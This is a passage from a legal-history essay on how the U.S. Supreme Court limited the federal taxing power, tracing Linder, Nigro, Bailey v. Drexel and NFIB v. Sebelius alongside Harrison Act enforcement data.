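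*Supreme Court*, a 2011 post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, defends this view and traces the later citations. The Court relied on *Linder* when it struck down several federal taxes in the 1920s and 1930s, and it kept citing the case after 1937, when it became much more willing to uphold federal regulation. In *Cloverleaf Butter v. Patterson* (1942), for example, the Court cited *Linder* for the rule that Congress may seek incidental health benefits only through provisions "reasonably adapted to the constitutional objects of the legislation".

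The post also disputes a footnote in a 1953 gambling tax case. In the footnote, the Court cited *Linder* as contrary to its rule that judges may limit a tax only if its provisions are "extraneous to any tax need". The post argues that the two decisions agree, because deciding when a doctor may prescribe was extraneous to any tax need. That is a fair point about the principle, but the Court did not use *Linder* to strike down a supporting rule in any of the decisions after 1937 that the post lists.

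The weak reading better explains why Holmes and Brandeis joined the opinion. Both had voted to uphold the Act's rules on sales in *Doremus*, and they could accept a narrow interpretation of the Act without changing their minds about Congress's power. McReynolds's wording also supports the weak reading. He wrote that a broader Act would meet "grave constitutional difficulties", not that it would be void, and he reserved invalidity for provisions aimed "solely" at something "plainly" within state power. A competent drafter could usually avoid that description by finding some use for the rule in tax collection.

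Both readings appeared in *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1936), which upheld a federal electricity program. Chief Justice Hughes cited *Linder* for the principle that Congress may not use its powers as a pretext. Justice Brandeis cited it as an example of reading a statute to avoid a constitutional problem, in a separate opinion that became a standard guide to judicial restraint.

The weak reading describes more accurately what the Court decided in 1925, but it omits the Court's reasons. Someone asking a judge to strike down a clearly written supporting rule would do better to start with the lamp oil case, in which the Court refused to enforce one, and use *Linder* for the standard that such rules must meet.

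### A working test for supporting rules

McReynolds's reasoning suggests asking what untaxed dealing each supporting rule would prevent or reveal. To answer, the government has to identify who owes the tax, describe a likely way for that person to avoid paying, and explain how the rule blocks it or leaves evidence of it. Neither a remote possibility of evasion nor the danger of the thing being taxed should be enough to justify a rule.

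The order forms easily meet this test because inspectors could match a wholesaler's sales against druggists' purchases. McReynolds quoted a 1922 decision, *United States v. Balint*, in which the Court explained that section 2 let tax officers supervise the trade closely and used criminal penalties to secure "recorded evidence of the disposition of such drugs".

Suppose that Congress had also required druggists to report every customer who received more than 100 grains of morphine in a month. The reports would help the collector find people who deal in morphine without paying the dealer's tax, because they need a supply. Behrman's patient, Willie King, whose prescriptions included 360 grains of morphine, would have been reported if he had them filled within a month, but Ida Casey would not. The rule would not forbid any sale, and it would leave every decision about treatment to the doctor.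 It should be valid under the taxing power because it helps collect the tax, though patients might raise a separate constitutional objection to the loss of privacy.

Suppose Congress had instead required doctors to cut every addict's dose by a tenth of the original amount each week, reaching zero after ten weeks. A doctor who continued into the eleventh week would be a criminal, even if the patient took each dose in front of him, had nothing left to sell and helped nobody avoid tax. The government could reply that addicts who receive less have less to resell. But that argument would justify cutting anyone's dose, and the reporting rule would help find resellers without restricting everyone else's treatment. The dosage rule should fail under *Linder*. It might have survived under the loosest wording in *Doremus*, because a judge could not say that it had nothing at all to do with collecting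 the revenue.

A limit on how much a doctor may hand over at one visit would be harder to judge. It would restrict treatment, but it would also reduce the leftover drugs that an untaxed dealer could sell. The size of the limit would probably matter, because a limit well above what patients ordinarily need would mainly obstruct resale, while one below that level would mainly control medical practice.

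### Medical practice and the commerce power

At least one trial judge quickly read *Linder* as a case about protecting the tax. In *United States v. Bush*, a federal case in Louisiana, Dawkins (1925) concluded that a doctor could prescribe what he honestly thought necessary to relieve an addict's suffering, unless he lacked good faith or had an ulterior purpose "calculated to defeat the collection of the tax".

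Later judges and lawyers have more often quoted McReynolds's sentence about medical practice being beyond federal control. The Court rejected a constitutional immunity for doctors in *Lambert v. Yellowley* (1926), although the sentence seems to grant one when read alone. During Prohibition, Congress limited how much wine and liquor doctors could prescribe, and a doctor named Lambert sued to stop officials from enforcing the limits. Brandeis wrote for the Court that a doctor's right to give patients alcohol was subordinate to the powers that the Eighteenth Amendment gave Congress, whatever the doctor believed about its medicinal value. So Congress could control what doctors prescribed if it had another power that covered the subject.

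The sentence reappeared in the Ninth Circuit's *Conant v. Walters* (2002). California voters had legalized medical marijuana in 1996 for patients whose doctors recommended it. Federal officials responded by threatening doctors who recommended it with the loss of the registration they need to prescribe controlled drugs. The court barred the government from revoking a registration, or opening an investigation, merely because a doctor had sincerely recommended marijuana.

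The court based its ruling on freedom of speech. Chief Judge Mary Schroeder quoted *Linder* only near the end, to show that the ruling was consistent with the states' traditional role in regulating professions. Judge Alex Kozinski, concurring, relied more on the rule that Congress may not force states to carry out federal policy. He thought the threats would in practice force California to keep medical marijuana illegal, because the state's exemption depended on a doctor's recommendation. Neither argument protected a doctor who gave a patient the drug, as Linder had. Both sides agreed that a doctor who prescribed or dispensed marijuana would break federal law.

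By then federal drug law no longer depended on a tax. In 1970 Congress replaced most of the older statutes with the Controlled Substances Act, which rests on the commerce power. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that this power let Congress ban even marijuana that California patients grew or possessed for their own medical use, because Congress could reasonably think the ban necessary to control the interstate market.

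In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the line between drug control and medicine under the Controlled Substances Act. Oregon let doctors prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill patients who asked for them. In 2001 the U.S. Attorney General declared that assisting suicide was not a legitimate medical purpose, so a doctor who prescribed a controlled drug for it would violate the Act. The Court rejected this interpretation 6–3.

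Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion for the majority resembles the weak reading of *Linder*. He wrote that Congress had barred doctors from using prescriptions as a cover for drug dealing but had shown no intention of regulating medicine generally, and that the Court would not infer such a large change from vague language. But the constitutional background was completely different. Kennedy said there was "no question" that the federal government could set uniform national standards for health and safety. He found one area in which Congress had set general standards of medical practice in connection with the Act, when in 1970 it told the health secretary to determine the proper methods for treating narcotic addicts. McReynolds had stressed in 1925 that Congress had not attempted to do this.

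The dissenters were just as clear about federal power. Justice Antonin Scalia acknowledged that preventing assisted suicide is not among the enumerated powers, but pointed out that neither is preventing drug addiction. Congress had long used its power over commerce to protect public morals, such as by banning the shipment of lottery tickets between states. Scalia relied on the answer in *Webb* that McReynolds had limited to its facts for the meaning of "prescription". Justice Clarence Thomas, who had dissented in the marijuana case, still favored stricter limits on federal power under the drug law, but considered that argument "water over the dam".

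McReynolds's sentence about medicine is therefore no longer a reliable statement of federal power in general. Congress can control a great deal of medical practice if it uses its power over interstate commerce and says clearly what it is doing. The sentence still supports a challenge to a rule that the government can defend only as part of a tax.

Congress gained more control over registration when it moved from the taxing power to the commerce power. The Harrison Act tied registration to paying a tax. The Controlled Substances Act lets the Attorney General refuse or revoke a doctor's registration if it would be "inconsistent with the public interest", after considering five factors that include the doctor's record and any threat to public health and safety.

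## The Harrison Act after Linder: Nigro (1928) and enforcement in practice

For three years after *Linder*, it was unclear whether the rest of the Harrison Act would survive. Early in 1926, in *United States v. Daugherty*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a fifteen-year narcotics sentence. McReynolds, writing for the Court, added a remark that the decision did not require. He recalled how sharply the justices had split in *Doremus* over whether the Act was constitutional, and said that *Linder* and the decisions against federal child labor laws "may necessitate a review of that question if hereafter properly presented". The law professor A. Christopher Bryant, in *Nigro v. United States* (2012), calls this extraordinary because McReynolds was in effect inviting a challenge.

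The next challenger, Alston, had a weak case. He had pleaded guilty in Iowa to buying morphine and cocaine from packages without tax stamps, which Congress had made a crime in 1919, and he argued that the whole Act regulated matters belonging to the states. In *Alston v. United States* (1927), McReynolds rejected the argument in a few sentences. He wrote that the stamp rules did not absolutely prohibit buying or selling, had "produced substantial revenue", and had no necessary connection with any part of the Act that was open to reasonable dispute. A missing stamp suggests that nobody has paid the tax, so banning sales from unstamped packages protects the tax directly. McReynolds upheld only the stamp provisions, and Bryant reads the opinion as saving the stronger argument, against the rules on who could buy, for a later case.

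### Nigro and the form a buyer could not get

*Nigro v. United States* (1928) reached the U.S. Supreme Court from the conviction of Frank Nigro, an unregistered seller. According to the Court's opinion, prosecutors charged him and Roy Williams with selling an ounce of morphine to A. L. Raithel without an official order form. Williams was never caught, and Nigro received five years in the federal penitentiary at Leavenworth.

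Raithel was not a registered dealer, so he could not get a form, and Nigro could obey the rule only by refusing to sell to him. Nigro's lawyers argued that the rule covered only sellers who had to register, and that it was unconstitutional if it covered everyone. A form would have recorded the sale no matter who held it, so they also asked why Congress, if it cared only about revenue, had not let unregistered people buy forms too.

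The government replied that the narrow reading would leave a gap. It argued that the 1919 amendments required only those who dealt in stamped packages to register. A peddler with only unstamped stock would then escape both the registration requirement and the order-form rule, although he would still be breaking the stamp law.

Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for six justices, sided with the government. He said the Court had to treat the Act as a tax, because "otherwise it would be no law at all". Everything in the order-form section therefore had to help collect the tax or prevent evasion, and the section would fail if it could not reasonably be read that way. In principle this test was as strict as the one in *Linder*, but Taft was much more willing than McReynolds had been to assume that evasion was likely.

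He pointed out that morphine is easy to hide, and that addicts will lie and pay high prices to get it. He reasoned that a tax on such a product, like the tax on liquor, needs unusual protection. A missing form showed at once that a sale was illegal, so an inspector didn't have to check whether the seller was registered. The rule would also make it harder for a registered druggist's employee, who could lawfully handle the drugs without registering, to sell some on the side. And a buyer like Raithel might resell what he bought.

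The employee is Taft's best example, because drugs could plausibly leave the taxed trade that way. The inspector's convenience is a weak reason for banning a sale. Taft never directly explained why an unregistered buyer should be unable to get a form. The closest he came was to say that the forms created a register of lawful buyers alongside the register of sellers.

Taft also had to distinguish *United States v. Katz* (1926), in which the Court had refused to read a Prohibition record-keeping rule as requiring bootleggers to record their own crimes. He reasoned that an order form was more than a record of a past sale. It certified that the sale in progress was legal, so its absence helped expose an illegal one.

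### What the 1919 increases changed

Taft's other argument relied on the Act's revenue. In February 1919 Congress had raised the one-dollar tax to $24 for importers and manufacturers, $12 for wholesalers, $6 for retailers and $3 for doctors, and added the tax of one cent an ounce on the drugs. Taft put the yield at about $1 million a year, and nearly $9 million since the change. He wrote that the increase had removed any doubt that the Act was a real tax.

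Official figures support his estimate. Extracts from the report of the Commissioner of Internal Revenue (1926) put collections at $981,739 in the year to June 1926 and $1,090,933 in the year before. At the 1919 rates, the report's 143,879 registered practitioners would have owed about $432,000 and its 48,459 retail dealers about $291,000. The tax on the drugs themselves came to only about $106,000. Most of the money therefore came from doctors and druggists paying a few dollars a year. Nigro's sale cost the Treasury at most $6.01.

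Congress did not change the order-form section in 1919. The Court had upheld it by one vote in *Doremus*, when the tax was nominal, and upheld it by three in *Nigro*. Justice Van Devanter, who had dissented in *Doremus*, joined the majority in *Nigro* without explaining why.

Revenue is good evidence that a charge is a tax, but it does not show that a particular rule helps to collect that tax. Taft treated it as evidence of both, saying that the 1919 amendment had removed any doubts about the order forms as well. This is partly reasonable, because a government with more revenue at stake can justify more precautions. In practice, courts are more willing to accept supporting rules when the tax raises substantial revenue.

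That lesson would help the government defend a compute tax that raised hundreds of millions of dollars, but not all of Taft's reasoning would apply. He defended the order forms largely because morphine is easy to hide. A large training run is difficult to hide, so the government would find it harder to argue that it must limit who may buy computing power to protect the tax.

### The dissent: tobacco, diamonds and silk

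McReynolds dissented, joined by Justice George Sutherland. He could not see how Congress would collect more tax by requiring secret sellers to do "an impossible thing", which was to obtain a form that their customers could not get. He called the government's explanation "fanciful". He wrote that the real purpose was to confine the drugs to registered people and holders of prescriptions, and that this was a matter for the states.

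McReynolds then applied the majority's reasoning to tobacco, diamonds and silk. He wrote that many people thought smoking should be suppressed, that a craving for diamonds led to extravagance and often to crime, and that silk reduced the demand for cotton and wool. He thought Congress could tax the sellers of all three, but plainly could not limit sales to the small class of people who could obtain official forms and then call that limit a way to collect the tax.

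Taft did not answer this in his opinion. He could have said that tobacco and silk are bulky and their buyers have no reason to hide, but diamonds are easier to conceal than morphine. The example shows a weakness in reasoning that depends on how easily people can smuggle something.

Justice Pierce Butler, whom Sutherland also joined, dissented on narrower grounds. Section 1 already made it a crime to sell without registering, so he read section 2 as regulating only how registered sellers made sales. That reading left no constitutional question to decide.

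Bryant, whose subtitle calls *Nigro* "the most disingenuous Supreme Court opinion, ever", compares the decision to letting Congress ban all sales of alcohol to make sure that distributors paid the alcohol tax. That comparison goes too far, because the medical trade in narcotics continued and paid the tax. Manufacturers sold 467,349 ounces inside the country in the year to June 1926, and a rule against sales outside that trade could protect some of the revenue. But Bryant is right that the rule closed the nonmedical market completely. Every sale there was a crime, so the government could not collect tax on it.

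*Nigro* left *Linder*'s ruling on doctors in place, so doctors still had the defense that Linder had won. Taft mentioned *Linder* only when he quoted the doubt from *Daugherty*.

### Clinics and convictions

By the time Linder won his case in 1925, the public clinics for addicts had already closed. After *Webb* made doctors afraid to prescribe, cities and towns opened clinics that sold morphine cheaply to registered addicts. The historian David Courtwright counts 35 of them in *A Century of American Narcotic Policy*. Not all were well run, and some aimed to wean patients off the drug while others supplied them indefinitely. Treasury officials closed them all, most within a year of opening, through critical inspections, threats and legal pressure. The last, in Shreveport, Louisiana, stopped maintaining addicts on February 10, 1923.

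Other sources count more clinics. The Council on Mental Health's *Report on Narcotic Addiction* (1957) puts the number at about 44 and notes that Treasury agents had suggested some of them. Harney (1964), in *The Narcotic Situation in the U.S.A. in the Early 1900s*, gives the same figure and calls the clinics a "dismal failure".

The best evidence on prosecutions is the government's annual count. The table's figures for 1920 to 1925 come from King's *The Drug Hang Up*, those for 1926 from the Commissioner, and those for 1928 and 1933 from King's earlier article, *The Narcotics Bureau and the Harrison Act* (1953).

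| Year | Cases or violations reported | Convictions |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1920 | 3,477 | 908 |
| 1921 | 4,014 | 1,583 |
| 1925 | 10,297 | 5,600 |
| 1926 | 10,342 | 5,120 |
| 1928 | 8,653 | 4,738 |
| 1933 | 3,468 | 1,694 |

Convictions fell by less than a tenth in the year after *Linder*. The large drop came later, and these figures do not link it to the case. The average sentence rose from about 16 months in 1926 to about 22 months in 1928.

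Few of the people convicted were doctors. Of the 5,120 convictions in 1926, 4,835 were of people not entitled to register, such as street dealers, and 62 were under a separate law on smoking opium. The other 223 were of registered persons, who included druggists and wholesalers as well as doctors. The report does not count doctors separately.

The number of convictions, however, understates the pressure on registered people. Excluding penalties for failing to register and pay, the government had 6,411 cases against them that year, including those carried over from the year before. It settled 1,965 for money and dropped 1,409, and 2,802 were still pending at the end of the year. (The figure of 1,409 comes from the report's table and fits the totals; the report's text gives only 12.) A doctor could face months of investigation without reaching a jury. Some of these cases may have involved only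 careless records, so they cannot all be counted as harassment of doctors who treated addicts.

Some figures in King's book need more caution. He refers to 47,800 violations by registered persons that agents supposedly used as threats and then dropped, but his chapter gives no source for the number. It may include ordinary tax delinquency. In 1926 alone, the Commissioner counted 29,917 violations by registered persons. Of these, 23,506 were for failing to register and pay properly, and the government collected penalties for them. King also describes the 10,297 cases of 1925 as arrests, while the Commissioner calls them criminal cases reported. King puts the number of federal prisoners in 1928 at 7,138 in the book but 7,738 in the article. In both, 2,529 of them, about a third, were serving time for narcotics.

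The registration system worked well on those who registered. Wholesalers and manufacturers filed monthly returns, which officials used to identify buyers whose purchases looked excessive. This helped a field force of fewer than 300 agents decide whom to inspect. Even King, in *Narcotic Drug Laws and Enforcement Policies* (1957), calls the Act an "unqualified success" as a regulatory measure, because lawfully imported drugs were rarely diverted. In his account, it failed against smuggled drugs, which never entered the recorded trade.

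### Did official guidance change?

On June 23, 1928, ten weeks after *Nigro*, the Treasury replaced its 1923 instructions on treating addicts. The new pamphlet, the Bureau of Prohibition's *Treatment of Narcotic-Drug Addiction Permissible Under the Harrison Narcotic Law* (1928), reprinted a regulation that repeated almost word for word the *Webb* rule against keeping addicts comfortable. The footnotes cited *Webb*, *Behrman* and the 1920 *Jin Fuey Moy* decision, but not *Linder*.

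The pamphlet did let doctors supply patients with incurable diseases such as cancer, and old and infirm addicts who would collapse without the drug. The bureau also said that it had no duty to set doses, and that a doctor's good faith would depend on the facts and on medical opinion. But an ordinary addict could receive only the minimum needed to reach a hospital or other place of confinement, usually accompanied by a nurse or attendant. If Casey was simply an addict, as the indictment claimed, Linder would have broken these instructions by giving her four tablets to take away.

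The bureau could take this position partly because the Court's holding in *Linder* protected doctors who followed fair medical standards. A committee of the American Medical Association had condemned unsupervised treatment of addicts in 1924, so prosecutors could accept *Linder* and still argue that a particular doctor had fallen below those standards. Courtwright points out that even a successful defense left a doctor with legal fees and a damaged reputation. He adds that many doctors had come to dislike treating addicts, so fear of the Treasury was not the only reason they stopped.

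King reports that the lower federal courts mostly followed *Linder*, but that few significant cases reached them. The *Webb* wording was still in the regulations in 1949 and, according to King's later book, in the 1960s.

### The move to the commerce power

Congress kept the tax as the basis of federal narcotics control until 1970, when it repealed the Harrison Act and enacted the Controlled Substances Act. It could have switched to the commerce power much earlier, since by the early 1940s the Supreme Court had largely stopped enforcing the old limits on that power. After 1970, prosecutors no longer had to explain how a ban on selling morphine to someone like Raithel protected the revenue, because Congress could forbid the sale directly under the commerce power.

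## When a tax becomes a penalty: child labor (1922) and health insurance (2012)

The narcotics defendants challenged the rules attached to a tax. They could hardly call the tax itself a punishment, since a doctor owed only a few dollars a year. But if a payment works like a fine, the taxing power does not support it, and Congress needs some other power that lets it forbid the conduct. The Supreme Court struck down a federal tax on employers of children on that ground in 1922. In 2012, it applied the same test to the payment people owed for going without health insurance and upheld it as a tax.

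### From a shipping ban to a tax

Congress first tried to end child labor through its power to regulate interstate commerce. A 1916 law barred factories from shipping goods across state lines if, in the previous thirty days, they had employed children under 14, or had let 14- and 15-year-olds work more than eight hours a day, more than six days a week, or at night. The law also applied to mines, where the minimum age was 16. A father whose two sons worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued to stop the law.

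The Supreme Court sided with him by five votes to four in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918; reprinted in FindLaw, 2024). Justice Day, who wrote the deferential *Doremus* opinion nine months later, reasoned that making goods is not commerce. Congress could keep lottery tickets and liquor out of interstate trade because shipping them helped cause the harm. Cotton cloth was harmless, and the children had finished their work before the cloth left the mill. The government also argued that states with lax laws had an unfair advantage. Day answered that Congress had no general authority to even out such advantages.

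Justice Holmes, writing for the four dissenters, thought Congress could stop any part of interstate commerce it chose, whatever the indirect effect on matters the states controlled. He pointed to the margarine tax, which the Court had upheld even though the states controlled manufacturing.

Congress next tried a 10 percent "excise tax", imposed in February 1919 by the revenue act that also raised the narcotics taxes. It applied to the annual net profits of any mine or factory that broke the same limits on ages and hours.

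### Why the child labor tax was a penalty

In September 1921 a federal tax collector named Bailey billed the Drexel Furniture Company of North Carolina $6,312.79 because it had let a boy under 14 work in its factory during 1919. The amount implies that the company made a profit of about $63,000 that year. Drexel paid under protest and sued for a refund. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company by eight votes to one in the *Child Labor Tax Case* (1922), usually called *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture*.

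Chief Justice Taft asked whether Congress had imposed a tax that happened to discourage child labor, or had used a so-called tax to punish it. He began with the amount, which was a tenth of an employer's entire profits whether it had employed five hundred children for a year or one child for a day. An ordinary excise grows with the quantity taxed, as the margarine tax grew with every pound, but employing a second child did not increase this tax. The amount depended on the profits of the whole business, including those from the work of adults. The company's lawyers said that Congress had set the sum "precisely as the criminal judge arrives at the fine".

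The government argued that Congress might have wanted to raise revenue by taxing the privilege of producing goods more cheaply with child labor. That would explain a tax on the wages saved or on each child employed, but not why a furniture company should owe a tenth of its profits for employing one boy.

Taft next noted that only employers who knew a child was under age had to pay, though an employer who had made a mistake had to prove it. "Scienter is associated with penalties not with taxes", he wrote, using the legal term for guilty knowledge. Punishment usually depends on blame, but a margarine maker who honestly miscounts his packages still owes tax on all of them, because the Treasury needs the money either way.

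Labor Department officials could also inspect the factories. Taft took this as further evidence of a penalty, because their normal job was to protect workers, not to collect revenue. This was probably his weakest point. The statute let labor officials inspect when the Commissioner of Internal Revenue asked, and a tax office with little experience of checking children's ages might sensibly ask for help.

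Taft treated these features as signs of a more basic problem. Congress had written a detailed code about whom a business could employ and for how long, and then charged businesses that departed from it. It had adopted "the criteria of wrongdoing" and attached a heavy payment to them, though it had not formally made the employment illegal. Taft warned that if the Court allowed this, Congress could take over any subject reserved to the states in the same way.

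Taft had to explain why the Court had upheld the taxes on bank notes and margarine. In those cases, he wrote, the challengers had objected only to a high rate on something that Congress could tax. He conceded that the Court might not be free to call an excise on a commodity a penalty merely because it was heavy.

This distinction is less clear than it seems, because the margarine law also favored one way of doing business, selling the product white, and taxed colored margarine at forty times the rate. But makers of colored margarine paid by the pound, whether or not they knew the rules. Congress might therefore have had a better chance in court with a flat charge, however high, for every day a child worked, collected by the Treasury alone. Taft did not say that such a tax would be valid, and a charge that began with a child's ninth hour of work would still have looked like a way to enforce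 an eight-hour day.

Taft also had to distinguish *Doremus*, which he described as allowing only supporting rules that were "naturally and reasonably adapted to the collection of the tax". McReynolds adapted this wording in *Linder*.

On the same day, in *Hill v. Wallace*, the Court struck down a tax of 20 cents a bushel on contracts to sell grain for future delivery. Traders could avoid the tax by using an exchange that the Secretary of Agriculture had approved. For approval, an exchange had to prevent price manipulation, admit farmers' cooperatives and follow other rules mostly unrelated to collecting a tax.

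Only Justice John Clarke dissented in *Drexel*, without giving reasons. Holmes, Brandeis and McKenna had voted to uphold the shipping ban in 1918, but they joined Taft in striking down the tax and did not explain their votes. Perhaps they thought a ban on shipping goods between states clearly regulated commerce, while this tax was clearly a fine.

The Court overruled *Hammer* in 1941, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Hammer v. Dagenhart (1918)*, and accepted that Congress could regulate working conditions under the commerce power. Congress then no longer needed a tax to control child labor. Taft had remarked that the difference between a tax and a penalty may not matter when a government has the power to impose both.

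### The payment for going without health insurance

The difference between a tax and a penalty mattered again in 2012, when the Supreme Court ruled on the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The act provided that most people "shall" have health insurance, and that those without it would owe a payment with their income tax return. Congress called the payment a penalty and relied mainly on its power to regulate commerce. Five justices concluded that this power did not let Congress make people buy something, because a person who has not bought insurance is not yet engaged in the commerce Congress wanted to regulate. The requirement could therefore survive only as a tax.

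In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*), Chief Justice Roberts (2012) admitted that the law read most naturally as a command to buy insurance. But because courts should prefer a reading that saves a statute, he asked only whether it was "fairly possible" to read the law as a tax on people who did not buy insurance. Four other justices joined him in holding that it was.

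Roberts looked at how the payment worked and gave no weight to the word "penalty". The Court had departed from Congress's labels before, finding that the child labor "tax" was a penalty and, in the liquor and lottery cases of the 1860s, that the "licenses" Congress sold were taxes. Roberts turned Taft's observations into a three-part test: how heavy the burden is, whether liability depends on knowledge of wrongdoing, and which agency enforces the payment.

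The payment for going without insurance was moderate. Someone earning $35,000 in 2016 would owe about $60 for each uninsured month, and someone earning $100,000 about $200, while a policy would cost around $400 a month. By law the payment could never exceed the price of insurance, so many people might reasonably prefer to pay it. Drexel Furniture had no comparable choice, because no sensible manufacturer would give up a tenth of its profits to employ one boy.

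Liability did not depend on what the uninsured person knew or intended. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) alone collected the money, through the ordinary tax return, and Congress had barred it from prosecuting people who failed to pay. The amount varied with income, number of dependents and filing status, as income tax does, and people who earned too little to file a return owed nothing.

Roberts also relied on a forecast by the Congressional Budget Office. It expected the payment to raise about $4 billion a year by 2017, and about four million people a year to pay it, or roughly $1,000 each. He called raising at least some revenue "the essential feature of any tax". (Congress later cut the payment to zero, which led to a new challenge in *Texas v. United States*.)

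Roberts also argued that if going without insurance were unlawful, everyone who made the payment would be a lawbreaker, and he doubted that Congress had meant to create "four million outlaws". This is not strong evidence by itself, since legislators tolerate widespread speeding without making it lawful. A better argument was that no federal law imposed any consequence beyond the payment on a person who went without insurance, and the government agreed that anyone who paid had fully complied.

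### Influence, choice and the upper limit

Roberts wrote that Congress may use a tax to change behavior. Congress plainly wanted more people to buy insurance, but it had also passed some of the earliest tariffs to get Americans to buy fewer foreign goods. He noted that taxes could make up more than half the price of cigarettes, partly to encourage smokers to quit. He added that Congress may even tax people for doing nothing, because the Constitution expressly provides for a tax on each person simply for existing.

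In his account, such a tax is not a command because the payer has "a lawful choice to do or not do a certain act". Congress may punish people who refuse to pay the tax they owe, but once they have paid, the government may not also punish them for the taxed choice. Under the commerce power, by contrast, Congress can forbid an act and imprison anyone who does it.

Roberts wrote that the taxing power lets Congress require a payment into the Treasury, "no more". Read literally, that would have freed Charles Linder, who was a registered doctor, and voided the narcotics order forms. Roberts was probably describing the tax alone, and he did not discuss supporting rules. But his account helps explain why those rules need their own justification, because a rule that forbids a sale even when someone is willing to pay every tax on it leaves that person no lawful choice.

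The Court did not decide how high a charge can be before it is too punitive to count as a tax, because the insurance payment was a tax even under what Roberts called "our narrowest interpretations of the taxing power". The price of insurance is not a general ceiling, since he used it only to show that this payment was low enough, and he cited with approval earlier decisions upholding taxes on marijuana and sawed-off shotguns, which were far higher relative to the price of the goods.

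### The dissent

Justices Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas and Samuel Alito answered Roberts in a joint dissent. They framed the issue as whether Congress had enacted a tax, not whether it could have. In their view, Congress had ordered people to buy insurance and punished those who did not. They noted that Congress had used the word "penalty" eighteen times and had put the provision in the main part of the Act, not among the revenue provisions.

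The dissenters' strongest evidence, which Roberts did not answer, was the exemptions. Congress excused some people, such as prisoners and those with religious objections, from the requirement to have insurance. It excused others, including people who could not afford coverage, only from the payment. If the law only taxed the uninsured, Congress had no reason to separate the two groups.

The dissenters also thought Roberts's three-part test proved little. They noted that many penalties apply to people who did not know they were breaking the law, that the IRS collects many penalties, and that the Department of Health and Human Services helped decide who was exempt. These are fair criticisms of the test as a checklist, but Roberts did not claim that every charge without a knowledge requirement is a tax, and he said that Congress could not gain a power to impose criminal fines by having the IRS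 collect them.

The deeper disagreement was about whether courts can treat a penalty as a tax, as well as a tax as a penalty. The dissenters accepted that a very heavy "tax" may really be a penalty, as in *Drexel*. But they wrote that the Court had never found a penalty for breaking the law "so trivial as to be in effect a tax". They objected that if judges could turn a penalty into a tax, legislators would not have to vote for the tax themselves. Taxes are unpopular, so the Constitution requires revenue bills to begin in the House, whose members face voters every two years. Congress had considered and rejected a version of the law with an openly labeled tax.

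Roberts replied with a hypothetical law requiring homeowners without energy-efficient windows to pay the IRS $50. He argued that everyone would call the payment a tax if Congress gave it no name, so calling it a "penalty" should not make the law invalid. The example is persuasive about the label but less so about the insurance law, because the hypothetical law does not also say that homeowners "shall" install the windows.

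### Is *Drexel* still good law?

The Supreme Court quoted Taft's warning about penalties from *Drexel* in a 1994 case on a Montana drug tax, and in 2012 both the majority and the dissenters treated *Drexel* as authority. EBSCO's reference entry *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co* describes the 1922 decision as "effectively overturned" by later cases, but that description fits *Hammer* better. The entry's view has some support in a footnote to *Bob Jones University v. Simon* (1974), where the Court remarked that it had abandoned its earlier distinctions between regulatory and revenue-raising taxes.

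*Not the Power to Destroy* (Cooter and Siegel, 2012) explains why interest in the distinction between taxes and penalties faded and returned. Between 1937 and 1995 the Court placed almost no limits on the commerce power, so Congress could usually penalize conduct directly and judges rarely had to separate taxes from penalties. The distinction mattered again when the Court resumed limiting that power.

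Cooter and Siegel want to keep the distinction between taxes and penalties, which they describe as two extremes. A pure penalty condemns the conduct, costs more than the offender usually gains, and rises for deliberate or repeated offenses. It stops nearly everyone, so it raises little money. A pure tax permits the conduct, costs less than the usual gain, and stays at the same rate even if the conduct is deliberate or repeated. It "dampens" the conduct without preventing it, so it raises revenue. They reject the idea that taxes raise revenue while penalties regulate, since tariffs have always done both.

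Some charges combine features of a tax and a penalty. The health insurance payment, for example, was worded like a penalty, but its amount was typical of a tax. Cooter and Siegel propose that judges classify such charges by the effect Congress could reasonably have expected. Under their test, a charge is a tax, whatever its name, if Congress could expect it to reduce the conduct without ending it, and so to raise revenue. It is a penalty if Congress could expect only that almost everyone would stop.

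Suppose that employing a boy instead of a man saved a factory $200 a year. A yearly tax of $50 per boy would still leave it $150 better off, and many factories would pay. A charge of $6,312.79 would be more than thirty times the saving, and almost none would knowingly pay it. On this theory, *Drexel* reached the right result, though Taft's contrast between revenue and regulation does not explain it well.

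The joint dissenters oppose this approach because they consider a payment imposed for breaking a legal command a penalty, even if millions of people choose to pay it. *The Taxing Power, The Affordable Care Act*, which defends the payment, notes that federal district courts in Virginia and Florida and some commentators had also denied that it was a tax before the Supreme Court ruled.

Precedent also poses a problem for Cooter and Siegel's test. They acknowledge that the bank note tax seemed likely to eliminate state notes and that the Court did not care whether the tax on colored margarine raised much money. Their test would probably make both taxes penalties, yet the Court upheld both, and Taft took care not to disturb either decision. Congress's power over currency could explain only the bank note decision.

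Cooter and Siegel observe that Roberts's analysis closely resembles their own, which they had circulated in draft before the decision, although he did not cite them. He did not adopt their test as a limit, however. He held that a charge that passes *Drexel* is a tax, but left open whether one that fails part of it must be a penalty. He added that in more recent cases the Court had usually declined to look closely at the regulatory motive or effect of measures that raise revenue. *Drexel* is therefore still good law, but it protects a moderate charge more reliably than it helps a taxpayer challenge a severe one.

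The table compares the two laws on the features the justices discussed. Each entry shows whether the feature suggests a tax or a penalty, and why.

| Feature | Child labor tax (1919) | Health insurance payment (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the statute (not decisive) | Tax: "excise tax" | Penalty: "penalty" |
| Size of the burden | Penalty: a tenth of a year's net profits | Tax: usually well below the price of insurance and never above it |
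| Link to the amount of conduct | Penalty: the same for one child as for five hundred | Tax: rose with the months a person went uninsured |
| Knowledge | Penalty: no payment after a proven honest mistake about age | Tax: knowledge made no difference |
| Enforcing agency | Penalty: labor officials could inspect alongside the Treasury | Tax: the IRS alone collected it, without prosecutions |
| Lawful choice to pay | Penalty: not formally illegal, but the charge enforced a code of ages and hours | Tax for the majority, penalty for the dissenters, who stressed "shall" |
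| Revenue | Unclear: Taft cited no estimate | Tax: about $4 billion a year expected by 2017 |
| Result | Struck down, 8–1 | Upheld, 5–4 |

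## Marijuana and gambling taxes: high rates and forced registration

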